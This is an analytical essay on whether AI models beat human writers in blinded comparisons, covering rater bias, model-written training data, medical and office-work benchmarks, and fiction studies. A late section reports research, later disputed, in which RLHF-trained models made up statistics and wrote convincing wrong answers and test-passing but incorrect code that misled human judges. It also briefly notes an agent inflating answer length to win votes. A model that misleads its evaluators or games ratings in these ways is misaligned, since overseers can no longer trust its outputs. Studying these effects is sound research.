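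This problem would usually make a model's lead over people look smaller. Suppose that a model wrote a share m of the supposedly human answers, that it was about as good as the model under test, and that the tested model wins a share w of comparisons with answers that people really wrote. Then

measured win rate = ½m + (1 − m)w

If a model wrote one third of the supposedly human answers, and the model under test wins 59% of comparisons with the truly human answers and half of the rest, its measured win rate is 56%. The hidden model-written answers pull the result towards 50%. If annotators used a much weaker model than the one under test, those answers could instead increase its lead.

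OpenAI's and Anthropic's comparisons from 2020 to 2022 came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so demonstrators' use of language models is unlikely to have affected them much. Llama 2 came out a few weeks after the Mechanical Turk study. Some of Llama 2's demonstrators could have used ChatGPT, in which case Meta was partly comparing one model with another, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

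Newer evidence shows that the practice continues, but gives no reliable rate for professional demonstrators. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 had noticed model-written responses in their data. This is a share of researchers, not of answers, and it excludes any cases they didn't notice. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions.

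Companies that sell training data forbid contractors from using AI to produce it. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to contractors on OpenAI projects, one of whom saw colleagues using AI "all the time" and losing their jobs for it. Reviewers' instructions say not to use AI detection tools, which they describe as unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern instead. Most of the work Cox describes is rating and reviewing, so the problem isn't confined to demonstrations. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to sometimes choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

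### How much of the lead goes away

Replacing text written for another purpose had the largest measured effect. When freelance summaries replaced the news references, Instruct Davinci's lead fell by about 85% in both faithfulness (from 34 percentage points to 5) and relevance (from 0.95 points to 0.14). Its lead in coherence disappeared, and the freelancers scored slightly higher. WebGPT's lead shrank by about two thirds when paid demonstrators replaced Reddit users, but the raters' instructions also changed. The paid writers may have been more careful as well as better informed about what raters wanted.

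None of these studies gave the same writers more time or a second reader, so the effect of carelessness has to be estimated. Suppose a flawless model's 56% win rate came entirely from botched human answers, as in the slip formula. If an editor fixed half of them, the model's win rate would fall to 53%. Fixing all of them would lower it only to 50%.

Only more skilled writers could beat the model, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Professional translators scored slightly higher than GPT-4 when translating from English on FLORES-200 and slightly lower on the WMT texts. The six freelancers had passed a writing trial but only tied with a 2022 model. However, they were generalists summarising the news, and physicians or other professionals writing about their own field would be a harder test for the model.

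## What happens when experts write and experts judge

If raters preferred models' answers only because the human-written examples were weak, models should lose to physicians on medicine, to accountants on accounting and to trained writers on fiction. Researchers have run comparisons like these since 2023, often with judges from the writers' own profession. None was designed to compare a model with the people who wrote its training examples. The results show how good human text can be and what expert judges notice, but they are less useful for explaining how a model can outdo the people it imitates.

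### Doctors answering strangers online

In 2023, Ayers and colleagues compared doctors' replies to patients' questions on a public online forum with replies from ChatGPT. The chatbot's replies scored higher for both quality and empathy. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* describes a repeat of the comparison with a large sample of online participants. The result was the same, and the participants also liked and trusted the chatbot's replies more.

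The human writers were doctors, but a doctor who answers a stranger on a forum can't examine the patient and has little reason to spend half an hour on the reply. The researchers who ran the repeat study found that the chatbot's replies had more medical information, more structure and more encouragement to follow up, and seemed less hurried, while the doctors' replies were more directive. Like the Reddit users whose answers raters liked less than WebGPT's, these doctors may have known the subject well, but the setting didn't call for their best writing.

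Newer models do well in this setting too. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, from October 2026, assessors rated replies to health questions on Reddit in ten areas, including empathy, referencing and recognition of uncertainty. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received more than 90% favourable ratings in nine of the ten areas. Reddit users tagged as physicians received at least 45% unfavourable ratings, also in nine areas.

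Doctors outperformed ChatGPT in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of real-world counselling about medicines. Their median answer was 77 words long, compared with 186 for ChatGPT, so longer answers aren't always rated higher. But the evaluators could easily recognize ChatGPT's answers, with those at each of three levels of experience identifying at least 69 of the 70.

People's beliefs about the author affect their ratings. In the repeat of Ayers's comparison, participants gave higher empathy ratings to replies they believed a doctor had written, whoever the real author was. They gave the highest ratings to chatbot replies that the researchers had presented as a doctor's. ChatGPT's answers about medicines may therefore have lost partly because the evaluators recognised them.

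### HealthBench

In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test made up of 5,000 realistic medical conversations that each need a reply. Doctors wrote answers to compare with the models'. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create the test. Its roughly 48,000 criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication quality, understanding of context and following instructions.

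Doctors set the criteria, most of which apply to a single conversation and describe something that a good reply should include or avoid. But GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, decides whether a reply meets each criterion, checking them one at a time. The reply's score is the points it earns divided by the points available.

In tests with models from September 2024, doctors writing without help scored lower than the models, but they could improve the models' answers by editing them. By April 2025, two newer OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, outscored the doctors without any human editing and matched or beat them in all five areas. The scores of OpenAI's models rose quickly, from 32% for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 60% for o3, and OpenAI later reported 67% for GPT-5.

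OpenAI made the test, the winning models and the grader, GPT-4.1, which was also one of the models tested. But grading against specific criteria leaves less room for favouritism than picking the better answer, and OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

*Does the Citation Matter* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, includes an independent check of the grader, GPT-4.1, on 3,000 examples that doctors had also graded. Its macro-F1 score was 0.707, almost the same as the 0.709 OpenAI had reported. Macro-F1 averages how well a grader identifies the criteria a reply meets and how well it identifies those the reply fails. If both outcomes were equally common, and the grader made both kinds of mistake equally often, 0.707 would mean it agreed with a doctor about 71% of the time.

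The doctors' grades in this check cover only 34 criteria that many conversations share. In the part of HealthBench that the study used, 85% of the criteria were each written for a single conversation, so the check covers a small part of a typical score.

About 70% of the criteria in the same selection describe something the reply should contain. A doctor who answers a worried parent in three accurate sentences will miss many of these points, which a long reply has more chances to earn. OpenAI also acknowledges that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers to medical questions, so the physicians were being scored on an unfamiliar kind of writing.

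### Specialists with unlimited time

OpenAI's next test, HealthBench Professional, gave the doctors better conditions. It came out in April 2026 and has 525 conversations in which a clinician asks a chatbot for help. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*, the doctors answered questions in their own specialty, with web access and as much time as they liked. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of the test, adds that they worked without AI tools. The scoring also deducted 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond an answer's first 2,000.

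The specialist doctors scored 43.7 out of 100. That was a few points below the best general models, GPT-5.4 (48.1) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (47.0), about level with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (43.8), and above xAI's Grok 4.2 (36.1), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product with medical search and reusable workflows.

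OpenMFM also breaks down the scores by type of task:

| Task | Share of the test | Doctors | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on patient care | 49% | 42.7 | about 51 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 27% | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
| Medical research | 15% | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |

Writing and documentation make up 27% of the test's tasks but more than half of the product's lead over the doctors. The product led by 32 points on these tasks, which accounts for 8.6 points of its 15.3-point overall lead. GPT-5.4 by itself wrote notes and letters only slightly better than the doctors did, so most of this gain must come from the way the product sets up the model. On patient care, however, GPT-5.4 by itself accounted for the product's entire lead. The Decoder notes that it is unclear how much of the product's advantage comes from its clinical features and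 how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark.

The choice of conversations put the models at a disadvantage. About a third came from doctors who were trying to make a model fail, and the test contains 3.5 times the natural share of difficult conversations. Difficulty was judged by how OpenAI's own models had performed. On typical conversations from doctors' ordinary work, ChatGPT for Clinicians beat the doctors 69.0 to 55.7. On difficult ones from ordinary work, it was statistically tied with them.

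The grading may have favoured the models, since GPT-5.4 graded answers that included its own. OpenAI also ran a smaller check that relied more directly on doctors. For 355 examples, three doctors independently named the sources an answer should cite, and ChatGPT for Clinicians cited those sources more often than human doctors did.

### Physicians who couldn't pick out the physician

In a smaller study, practising doctors compared a model's work with that of leading experts. In the case conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published since 1923, an expert receives the details of a difficult case, works through the possible diagnoses and argues for one in front of colleagues. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes Dr. CaBot, a system that writes the same kind of discussion. It gives a language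 model two similar past cases as examples and lets the model search 1.6 million medical journal abstracts.

Five internal medicine physicians read 62 discussions of 31 cases, with one discussion of each case by the original expert and one by Dr. CaBot. They correctly identified the source of 26% of the discussions. Guessing would have given about 50%, so they seem to have had the wrong idea of what a model's writing looks like. One physician credited a text by Dr. CaBot with "human speech patterns" and thought the expert's text sounded like AI.

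For 22 of the cases, the physicians also scored the discussions without knowing who had written them. They rated Dr. CaBot higher on the quality of its diagnoses, its reasons for each one, its citations and how engaging it was for learners.

Careless writers and ignorant judges are unlikely explanations for this result. The original experts were discussing cases for a leading journal, in a format they knew. But 22 cases is a small sample, and a system that can search 1.6 million abstracts has an advantage on citations. The language model may also have seen some of the published cases and their answers in training, although the team found similar performance on newer cases. Specialists in these diseases might have spotted mistakes that the internists missed.

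### Office work judged by colleagues

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a much larger blind comparison for office work, tested models against professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and concierges. The professionals had at least four years' experience, and 14 on average. They based the tasks on their own work, and each task included the request, any files it required and the finished product. The tasks then went through an average of five reviews each, and the professionals revised them in response.

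In one *GDPval* task, shown in the team's later conference presentation, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to produce a manual on reserving accommodation for new members, with screenshots and professional branding. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. *GDPval*'s human writers had relevant experience, proper pay and other professionals checking their work, which few people who write training examples have had.

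For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation ranked the human and model products without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The team collected three attempts at each task from each model, and three experts graded each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. Some graders may have guessed which products came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

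The graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. Under the rough model of rater noise used earlier, even a source that was better on every task would win only about 82% of comparisons.

#### Wins, ties and parity

In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. The graders judged 47.6% of its products to be as good as the professional's or better. This isn't a win rate, because it counts every tie as a success for the model. To get a win rate in which a tie counts as half a win for each side, we have to subtract half the ties:

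win rate = (wins + ties) − ½ × ties

Claude was therefore behind the professionals regardless of how many comparisons were ties. If 10% had been ties, for example, its win rate would have been 42.6%. Two equally good sources that tied 10% of the time would each have 55% wins plus ties, so a model can pass 50% on this measure without being as good as the professionals.

Later models went well past that point. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, from December 2025, reports that the model won or tied 70.9% of comparisons with professionals "according to expert human judges". The professionals won the other 29.1%, so GPT-5.2 won more often than they did if fewer than 41.8% of the comparisons were ties. The team's presentation of *GDPval* at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, gives about 74% for the top model, the newest figure presented alongside the expert grading.

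OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) reports even higher scores, 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, but labels them only as "wins or ties". People may not have judged these newer results, because OpenAI also has an automatic grader for GDPval, which agrees with human experts 66% of the time.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs a variant called GDPval-AA. A language model judges the work, and each model gets an Elo rating, as in chess, based on comparisons with other models. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with 1,890. The rating doesn't measure how it would do against a professional.

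#### What the expert graders rewarded

The models' scores from human judges rose by more than 20 percentage points within months. The professionals whose work was compared with the models' had the same level of experience, so the scores rose because the models improved, not because the human work got worse.

Even experts can judge work to be better because it is better presented. The graders rated Claude Opus 4.1 higher overall than GPT-5, although Claude stood out for its formatting and slide layouts and GPT-5 for its accuracy. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work more carefully, especially the layout, raised its win rate by five percentage points.

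The team also asked other experts to review GPT-5 products that had lost to a professional's. They most often judged the product acceptable but not as good as the professional's. They rated about 29% bad or worse, including about 3% that were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In 23% of cases, they disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's work.

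The models' win rates against the professionals were highest for tasks that took an expert less than two hours, and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Ordinary jobs also often involve finding out what a client wants, and GPT-5 did worse when the team cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, so that it had to work out for itself where to find data or how to format the product.

Experts who use AI are also harder to match than experts who work without it. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) compared the work of GLM 5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, with two expert-made products for each of the 220 tasks, one made without AI and one made with it. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the AI-assisted products only about half as often as the unassisted ones.

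A smaller Google model judged these comparisons. It agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 cases, and it could have favoured a style of presentation that AI-assisted experts share with models. But the result fits the early HealthBench finding that doctors could improve a model's answers even though they scored lower when writing alone. Experts can therefore have knowledge that a model lacks even when its answers score higher than theirs.

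### Fiction: the same passages, two kinds of reader

In one study of fiction, experts and ordinary readers judged the same texts. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing and paid them $75 per passage. Each passage was up to 450 words long and written in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The writers received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of what should happen in the passage, and they could take as long as they wanted.

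GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. Readers then saw a human passage and an AI passage without labels and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the one closer to its style. The readers were the 28 trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online.

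The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They divided the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained the model to write the passage from the description. This is SFT with published books as the demonstrations. They excluded the original passages used to create the writing tasks from the training data.

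They report the results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the corresponding win rates. Each ratio divides the odds that a reader chooses the AI passage by the odds that a reader chooses the human one. If p is the AI's win rate, the first odds are p/(1 − p) and the second are (1 − p)/p, so

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)]²

When the trained writers judged the quality of the prompted models' writing, the odds ratio was 0.13. Its square root, 0.36, gives a win rate of 0.36/1.36, or about 27%. The same calculation reproduces the win rates that Chakrabarty and colleagues report for the fine-tuned models. The table shows how often readers preferred the AI passage.

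| AI passage and question | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted model, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned model, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned model, closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

Before fine-tuning, the two groups reached opposite conclusions about quality. The general readers' agreement with one another about quality was barely above chance, at 0.08 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. Random disagreement could have pulled the general readers' overall preference towards 50%, but not past it in favour of the AI, so many of them must have liked something that the writers didn't.

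The difference seems to be partly that the trained writers disliked typical AI prose. The more likely a passage was to be AI-written, according to a commercial detector, the less they liked it, while the general readers didn't mark such passages down. The density of clichés explained about 16% of the effect among the trained writers, and all three measured features of style together explained about 25%, so most of what these writers were reacting to is still unidentified.

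After the AI was fine-tuned, the detector flagged 3% of its passages, down from 97%, and both groups preferred the AI passages. The trained writers preferred them for writing quality by a fairly narrow margin, between about 52% and 63% once the margin of error is included. But they agreed with each other even more than before, at 0.67. When freelancers tied with a model on news summaries, the raters hardly agreed on which summaries were better. Here the trained writers mostly agreed about each pair, and they chose the AI passage somewhat more often.

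#### What the fine-tuned models had that the writers did not

The fine-tuned models had learned from each author's complete works, while the human writers had 20 samples, so the models' lead on style is less surprising than their lead on quality. The models produced only one passage per author, so the result depends on 30 AI passages, each of which the researchers compared with three human ones. The two rounds differed in more than the fine-tuning, since the second used only GPT-4o and left out 20 of the authors. The passages were also too short, at 450 words, to show whether a writer can sustain a plot.

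When the researchers combined all the readers' verdicts, the fine-tuned model beat the human writers on quality for 28 of the 30 authors. But 21 of every 24 verdicts came from general readers, so this result mostly reflects their taste. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a similar result from a New York Times quiz, in which more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages and 54% preferred the AI's.

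The experiment is also evidence that good demonstrations can be very valuable. GPT-4o had already been trained on people's preferences, and the trained writers still disliked its prose. Training it further to imitate prize-winning authors raised its win rate with these judges from about 27% to 58%. The model outdid the graduate writers, but it hadn't learned from them, and the study didn't test whether readers preferred its prose to that of the authors it had imitated.

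There is less evidence here about how experts judge poetry. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence* cites studies in which people did little better than chance at telling newer models' poems from human ones, even when they felt very sure. That doesn't show which poems they thought were better, because readers can fail to identify the author and still have a clear preference, as the physicians did with Dr. CaBot's case discussions.

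### Expertise on each side

Expert writers did better against models than most earlier writers had, but only for a time. Professionals were slightly ahead of the best model on GDPval in September 2025 but clearly behind a few months later. Trained fiction writers easily beat prompted models but lost to fine-tuned ones. Careless or unqualified writers are still a good explanation for many of the comparisons from 2020 to 2022, but they can't explain these later results.

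Expert judges lowered the models' win rates in the one study that directly measured the effect of using them. Before fine-tuning, the AI's win rate on quality for the same passages of fiction was 30 percentage points lower with trained writers than with general readers. After fine-tuning, it was 12 points lower. We would expect this if ordinary raters reward surface features that don't impress experts. But the remaining 58% win rate suggests that the model had other strengths too.

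The size of this effect probably depends on the field. It might be larger in medicine than in fiction, because a general reader may not notice a wrong dose. GDPval used only expert graders, and the HealthBench scores came from a model applying doctors' criteria, so neither shows how ordinary raters would have chosen. OpenAI could measure the effect by showing GDPval's 220 pairs of work products to people outside the relevant occupations and comparing their choices with the experts'.

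## Do raters reward length, formatting and confidence?

General readers preferred fiction by prompted models to fiction by graduate writers, and random disagreement among raters could not have pushed that preference above 50%. In any comparison between a model and a person, raters' mistakes can explain the model's lead only if they tend to favour the model.

### Why careless rating can't create a preference

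Let p be the share of prompts on which the model's answer is truly better than the human one. Let a be the probability that a rater picks the better of two answers, whichever source it came from. A rater can side with the model by correctly choosing its better answer or by wrongly choosing its worse one, so

observed win rate = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)

Subtracting ½ from both sides and rearranging gives

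observed win rate − ½ = (2a − 1)(p − ½)

If raters do better than a coin flip, 2a − 1 lies between 0 and 1, so their errors pull the win rate towards 50% but never past it. Suppose the human answers are better on 60% of prompts and raters are right 84% of the time. The model then wins about 43% of comparisons instead of 40%, and it would win 50% if the raters only guessed.

The result changes if raters recognise good answers from one source more reliably than from the other. Let a_M be the probability that they pick the model's answer when it is better, and a_H the probability that they pick the human answer when that one is better. Then

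observed win rate = p·a_M + (1 − p)(1 − a_H)

If the two sources are equally good, so that p is ½, but raters recognise the better answer 90% of the time when the model wrote it and only 78% of the time when a human did, they will prefer the model's answer 56% of the time. WebGPT had the same win rate against its demonstrators. Whenever p is ½, the model's win rate exceeds 50% by half the difference between the two accuracies.

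Hiring more raters doesn't solve this problem, because a majority vote cancels independent mistakes but not a bias that most raters share.

### Raters who liked copied sentences

OpenAI's 2019 summarisation study is an early example of a bias shared by raters. Ziegler and colleagues had three raters judge each set of summaries and counted the majority's choice. A model that mostly copied whole sentences beat the Reddit users' own summaries 96% of the time, which random carelessness can't explain.

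The team had also trained a model on both human-written summaries and raters' choices. It copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news, but raters preferred the model that mostly copied in 80% of comparisons on Reddit and 74% on news. When the mostly copying model was compared with the first three sentences of the text, it won only 45% of comparisons on Reddit and 40% on news.

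Accuracy explains some of these choices. The model that copied less was accurate far less often, because its rewording introduced false statements such as swapped names. The researchers checked 30 of its Reddit summaries and 30 of its news summaries, and found that only 11 of the Reddit summaries and 20 of the news summaries were accurate. But they still thought the copied summaries were fairly poor.

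The working conditions probably made the bias worse. The model kept learning while raters worked, so some of a poor rater's choices might have shaped the reward model before the company managing the raters identified the problem. In the follow-up project, Stiennon and colleagues collected choices in large batches instead, and their more closely trained raters no longer favoured sentences copied from Reddit posts.

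### Comparing answers at equal length

The follow-up project's models learned to write longer summaries than the Reddit posters because raters liked them better. To estimate how the models would do without this advantage, the team fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices:

log [P(A wins) / P(B wins)] = s_A − s_B + λ log(length_A / length_B)

Each source of summaries has its own strength, s, and λ measures how much extra length helps. If two summaries are equally long, the logarithm of their length ratio is 0, so the last term disappears. The length-controlled win rate is the win rate that the equation predicts for equally long summaries.

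For example, suppose a model wins 70% of comparisons, its summaries are 20% longer than the human ones, and λ is 1.25. A 70% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.85. Length contributes 1.25 × log 1.2, or 0.23. Subtracting that leaves 0.62, which corresponds to a win rate of 65%.

The length and λ in this example are invented, but the correction is about the same size as the real one. Controlling for length lowered the RLHF models' win rates by about five percentage points, which left the larger model near 65%. Differences in length also explained about a third of that model's advantage over an SFT model of the same size.

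Adjusting for length can also discount useful information. In the example about the first date, the poster's summary has 21 words and the RLHF model's has 28. Some of the model's extra words add information, such as that the date is tomorrow and that the pair will cycle to the beach. Others, such as "Thanks!", are padding. The regression uses only the lengths and the verdicts, so it attributes the effect of both kinds of words to length. If raters choose longer summaries because they contain more of the post's important points, the adjustment removes part of what makes a summary good.

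The team's news scores suggest that content affected the ratings. Among T5's summaries, each extra 100 characters was associated with a quality score 0.30 points higher on the seven-point scale. Among the human-written highlights, which were about as long on average, the increase was 0.14. If raters rewarded length for its own sake, the two figures should be similar, although a difference this small could be chance.

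In another test, people edited summaries to improve them, and other raters compared the two versions without knowing which one had been edited. The raters preferred the edited version 88.6% of the time when it was longer than the original and 76.2% of the time when it was shorter. They usually recognised a better summary even when it had fewer words. They may have slightly preferred length, or adding a missing fact may improve a summary more than cutting a few words does.

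The larger reward model picked longer edits about as often as the raters did, but picked shorter ones only 66% of the time. A reward model can therefore exaggerate a mild preference among the raters it learned from, and RLHF then trains the language model to satisfy that exaggerated preference.

Some raters don't favour length. For *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected human judgements on 1,752 pairs of model answers. One answer in each pair came from a single baseline model, and the other was longer in about half the pairs and shorter in the rest. Always picking the shorter answer would have matched the raters' judgements 53% of the time, compared with 43% for always picking the longer one.

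The difference was largest for questions about a supplied text, at 66% to 28%, probably because such questions often need only a short answer. For brainstorming, the longer answer did slightly better. These 16 raters had passed a qualification test and spent about three minutes on each judgement, so they may have been more careful than volunteers on a public website.

### Style control on chat leaderboards

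Volunteers like these supply the votes for Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, the best-known public leaderboard for chat models. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings. Since May 2025, the default ranking has used style control, which extends length control to formatting by adding four features to the Bradley–Terry model: the length of each answer and its numbers of headings, list items and bold phrases.

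Each feature enters as a relative difference, (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B), so ten list items against five count the same as two against one. The adjusted rating estimates how a model would do if both answers had the same style. *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for questions about scientific literature, also treats length and formatting as possible distortions.

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to rate ten chat models that AI agents had trained from the same base model. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that chose a winner. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when more than 6.7 times as long.

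Style control reduced the gap between the best and worst of the ten models from 365 rating points to 208. According to the rating formula, the best would beat the worst 89% of the time before the adjustment and 77% after. NVIDIA's own chat version of the base model led the best of the ten by 21 points before the adjustment, but the two were tied after.

The agents then received the votes and had three more days to improve their models. One agent decided that length was "the only lever" on votes and pushed its model to write more. The median answer from the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens to 508. That model gained 172 points relative to NVIDIA's version, even with style control, while its benchmark scores hardly changed.

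Many of its earlier answers were probably too short to be useful, so some of this gain could be a real improvement that the benchmarks didn't measure. Some could also be bias that style control failed to remove. The model trained by GPT-6 Astra succeeded with shorter answers, cutting its median from 519 tokens to 305 while staying level with NVIDIA's version.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. When bold text was the only feature considered, answers with one standard deviation more of it had 27% higher odds of winning. This fell to 19% after adjusting for other formatting, and to about 11% after also adjusting for length and measures of language. These features tend to occur together, so an estimate for one feature alone partly reflects the others.

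An 11% increase in odds turns an even contest into a win rate of about 52.6%. That advantage is small in one vote, but a model that uses more bold text than its rivals gets it repeatedly. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

There is little evidence that the adjusted ranking measures ability better. The researchers compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of models' abilities that doesn't rely on arena votes. For the 38 models in both, the unadjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the index. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.70, a difference well within the margin of error, and adjusting for formatting, length and language lowered it to 0.64. In the votes on the ten agent-trained models, style control barely changed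 the correlation with benchmark scores.

Style control may therefore remove real quality along with bias. Alternatively, voters may value things benchmarks don't measure, such as a clear explanation. These arenas only compare models with each other, so we can't use them to measure how much of a model's lead over human writers comes from style.

### A confident tone hides mistakes

Raters can see that an answer is long or full of bold text, but the effect of a confident tone is harder to notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this effect by asking models to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do things. They used hidden instructions to make some answers sound cautious and uncertain and others authoritative and persuasive.

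One group of raters scored the answers' overall quality. Another looked for errors and was told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers also checked a sample themselves. The table shows how many answers each group thought contained a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Errors according to raters | Errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
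| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters got the order backwards, finding the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. Random mistakes would have shrunk the differences between the three rows but not reversed them, so this is the kind of systematic bias that can create a false preference.

The researchers checked only 300 answers for each type of error, spread over five kinds of instruction. Each percentage therefore rests on roughly 60 answers and perhaps 6 to 15 errors, so the exact figures are uncertain, but raters clearly missed most of the factual errors in authoritative answers. Anthropic's raters had similar trouble with the fluent but wrong account of the word "gaol".

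More assertive answers also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, but tone can't explain all of this because the hidden instructions changed what the models said as well as how they said it. When asked how to make sloe gin, a model told to sound cautious replied that it didn't know much about that and explained how to make regular gin instead. The authoritative version gave a recipe for sloe gin, which most people would prefer whatever its tone.

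An earlier part of the study included human-written reference texts alongside answers from four models. The paper reports that the references received the lowest quality scores, but this is true only of the raters who were also looking for errors. Raters who judged quality alone gave the references an average of 3.62 out of 5, in the middle of the models' range of 3.49 to 3.79.

The raters who looked for errors marked 8.3% of the references as factually wrong, a higher share than for any model. The researchers' own check didn't cover the references, so we don't know whether the human writers made more mistakes or only sounded less confident.

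### Training that raises approval but not correctness

If raters miss confident errors, training on their choices could make such errors more common. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

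Freelancers had three minutes to judge whether each answer about a passage was right, and they could consult the passage. Students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, one with a reward model made for the task and one with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model when a program passed its two easiest tests, to imitate the simple checks people had made in a trial.

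| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Wrong verdicts overall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model made for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, reward model based on arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

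People approved more of the answers after training, although hardly any more were correct. The freelancers in the first row ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This puts the accuracy a in the rater-error formula below ½, where mistakes can reverse a result rather than only pull it towards 50%.

After RLHF, the models' wrong answers were more convincing. In an argument about the cost of open-access publishing, the model made up supporting statistics, which a freelancer cited as a reason for agreeing. One incorrect program passed every test its student judge wrote but only 26.8% of the task's official tests. An incorrect program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test its judge tried.

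The freelancers also had only three minutes, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. They therefore had to rely heavily on the model's argument, so their verdicts are probably closer to those of hurried raters than of raters with time to check.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll then re-examined the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported serious problems with how the reading models had been trained. The code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, and the reward models never saw the passages. The language model had little chance to learn which answers were right, but it could still learn to make its arguments sound convincing.

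The critics repeated the version based on arena votes, but used a newer model, gave it full passages and let it reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They didn't rerun the other two versions or ask people to judge the new answers. Their results greatly weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate, at least on the reading task. The results don't affect the evidence that people under time pressure approve wrong answers when given a model's convincing arguments for them.

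### When the judge is another model

Language models now do much of the judging, including in some of the medical and office-work tests described earlier, but their judgments aren't evidence of what people prefer. Lyu and colleagues asked four models to compare human-written answers with models' answers, and all four strongly preferred the models' answers. The researchers suspect that the judges favored the style of model-written text and overlooked other qualities, such as correctness. The study's human raters compared only models' answers with each other, so the study doesn't show whether people would have agreed with the four models.

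One of the judges, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with human raters 66.2% of the time when comparing two models' answers, and 67.9% of the time when it could also consult a human-written answer. The human-written answers evidently contained information that helped with judging, even though the judge ranked such answers below models' answers when it compared them directly.

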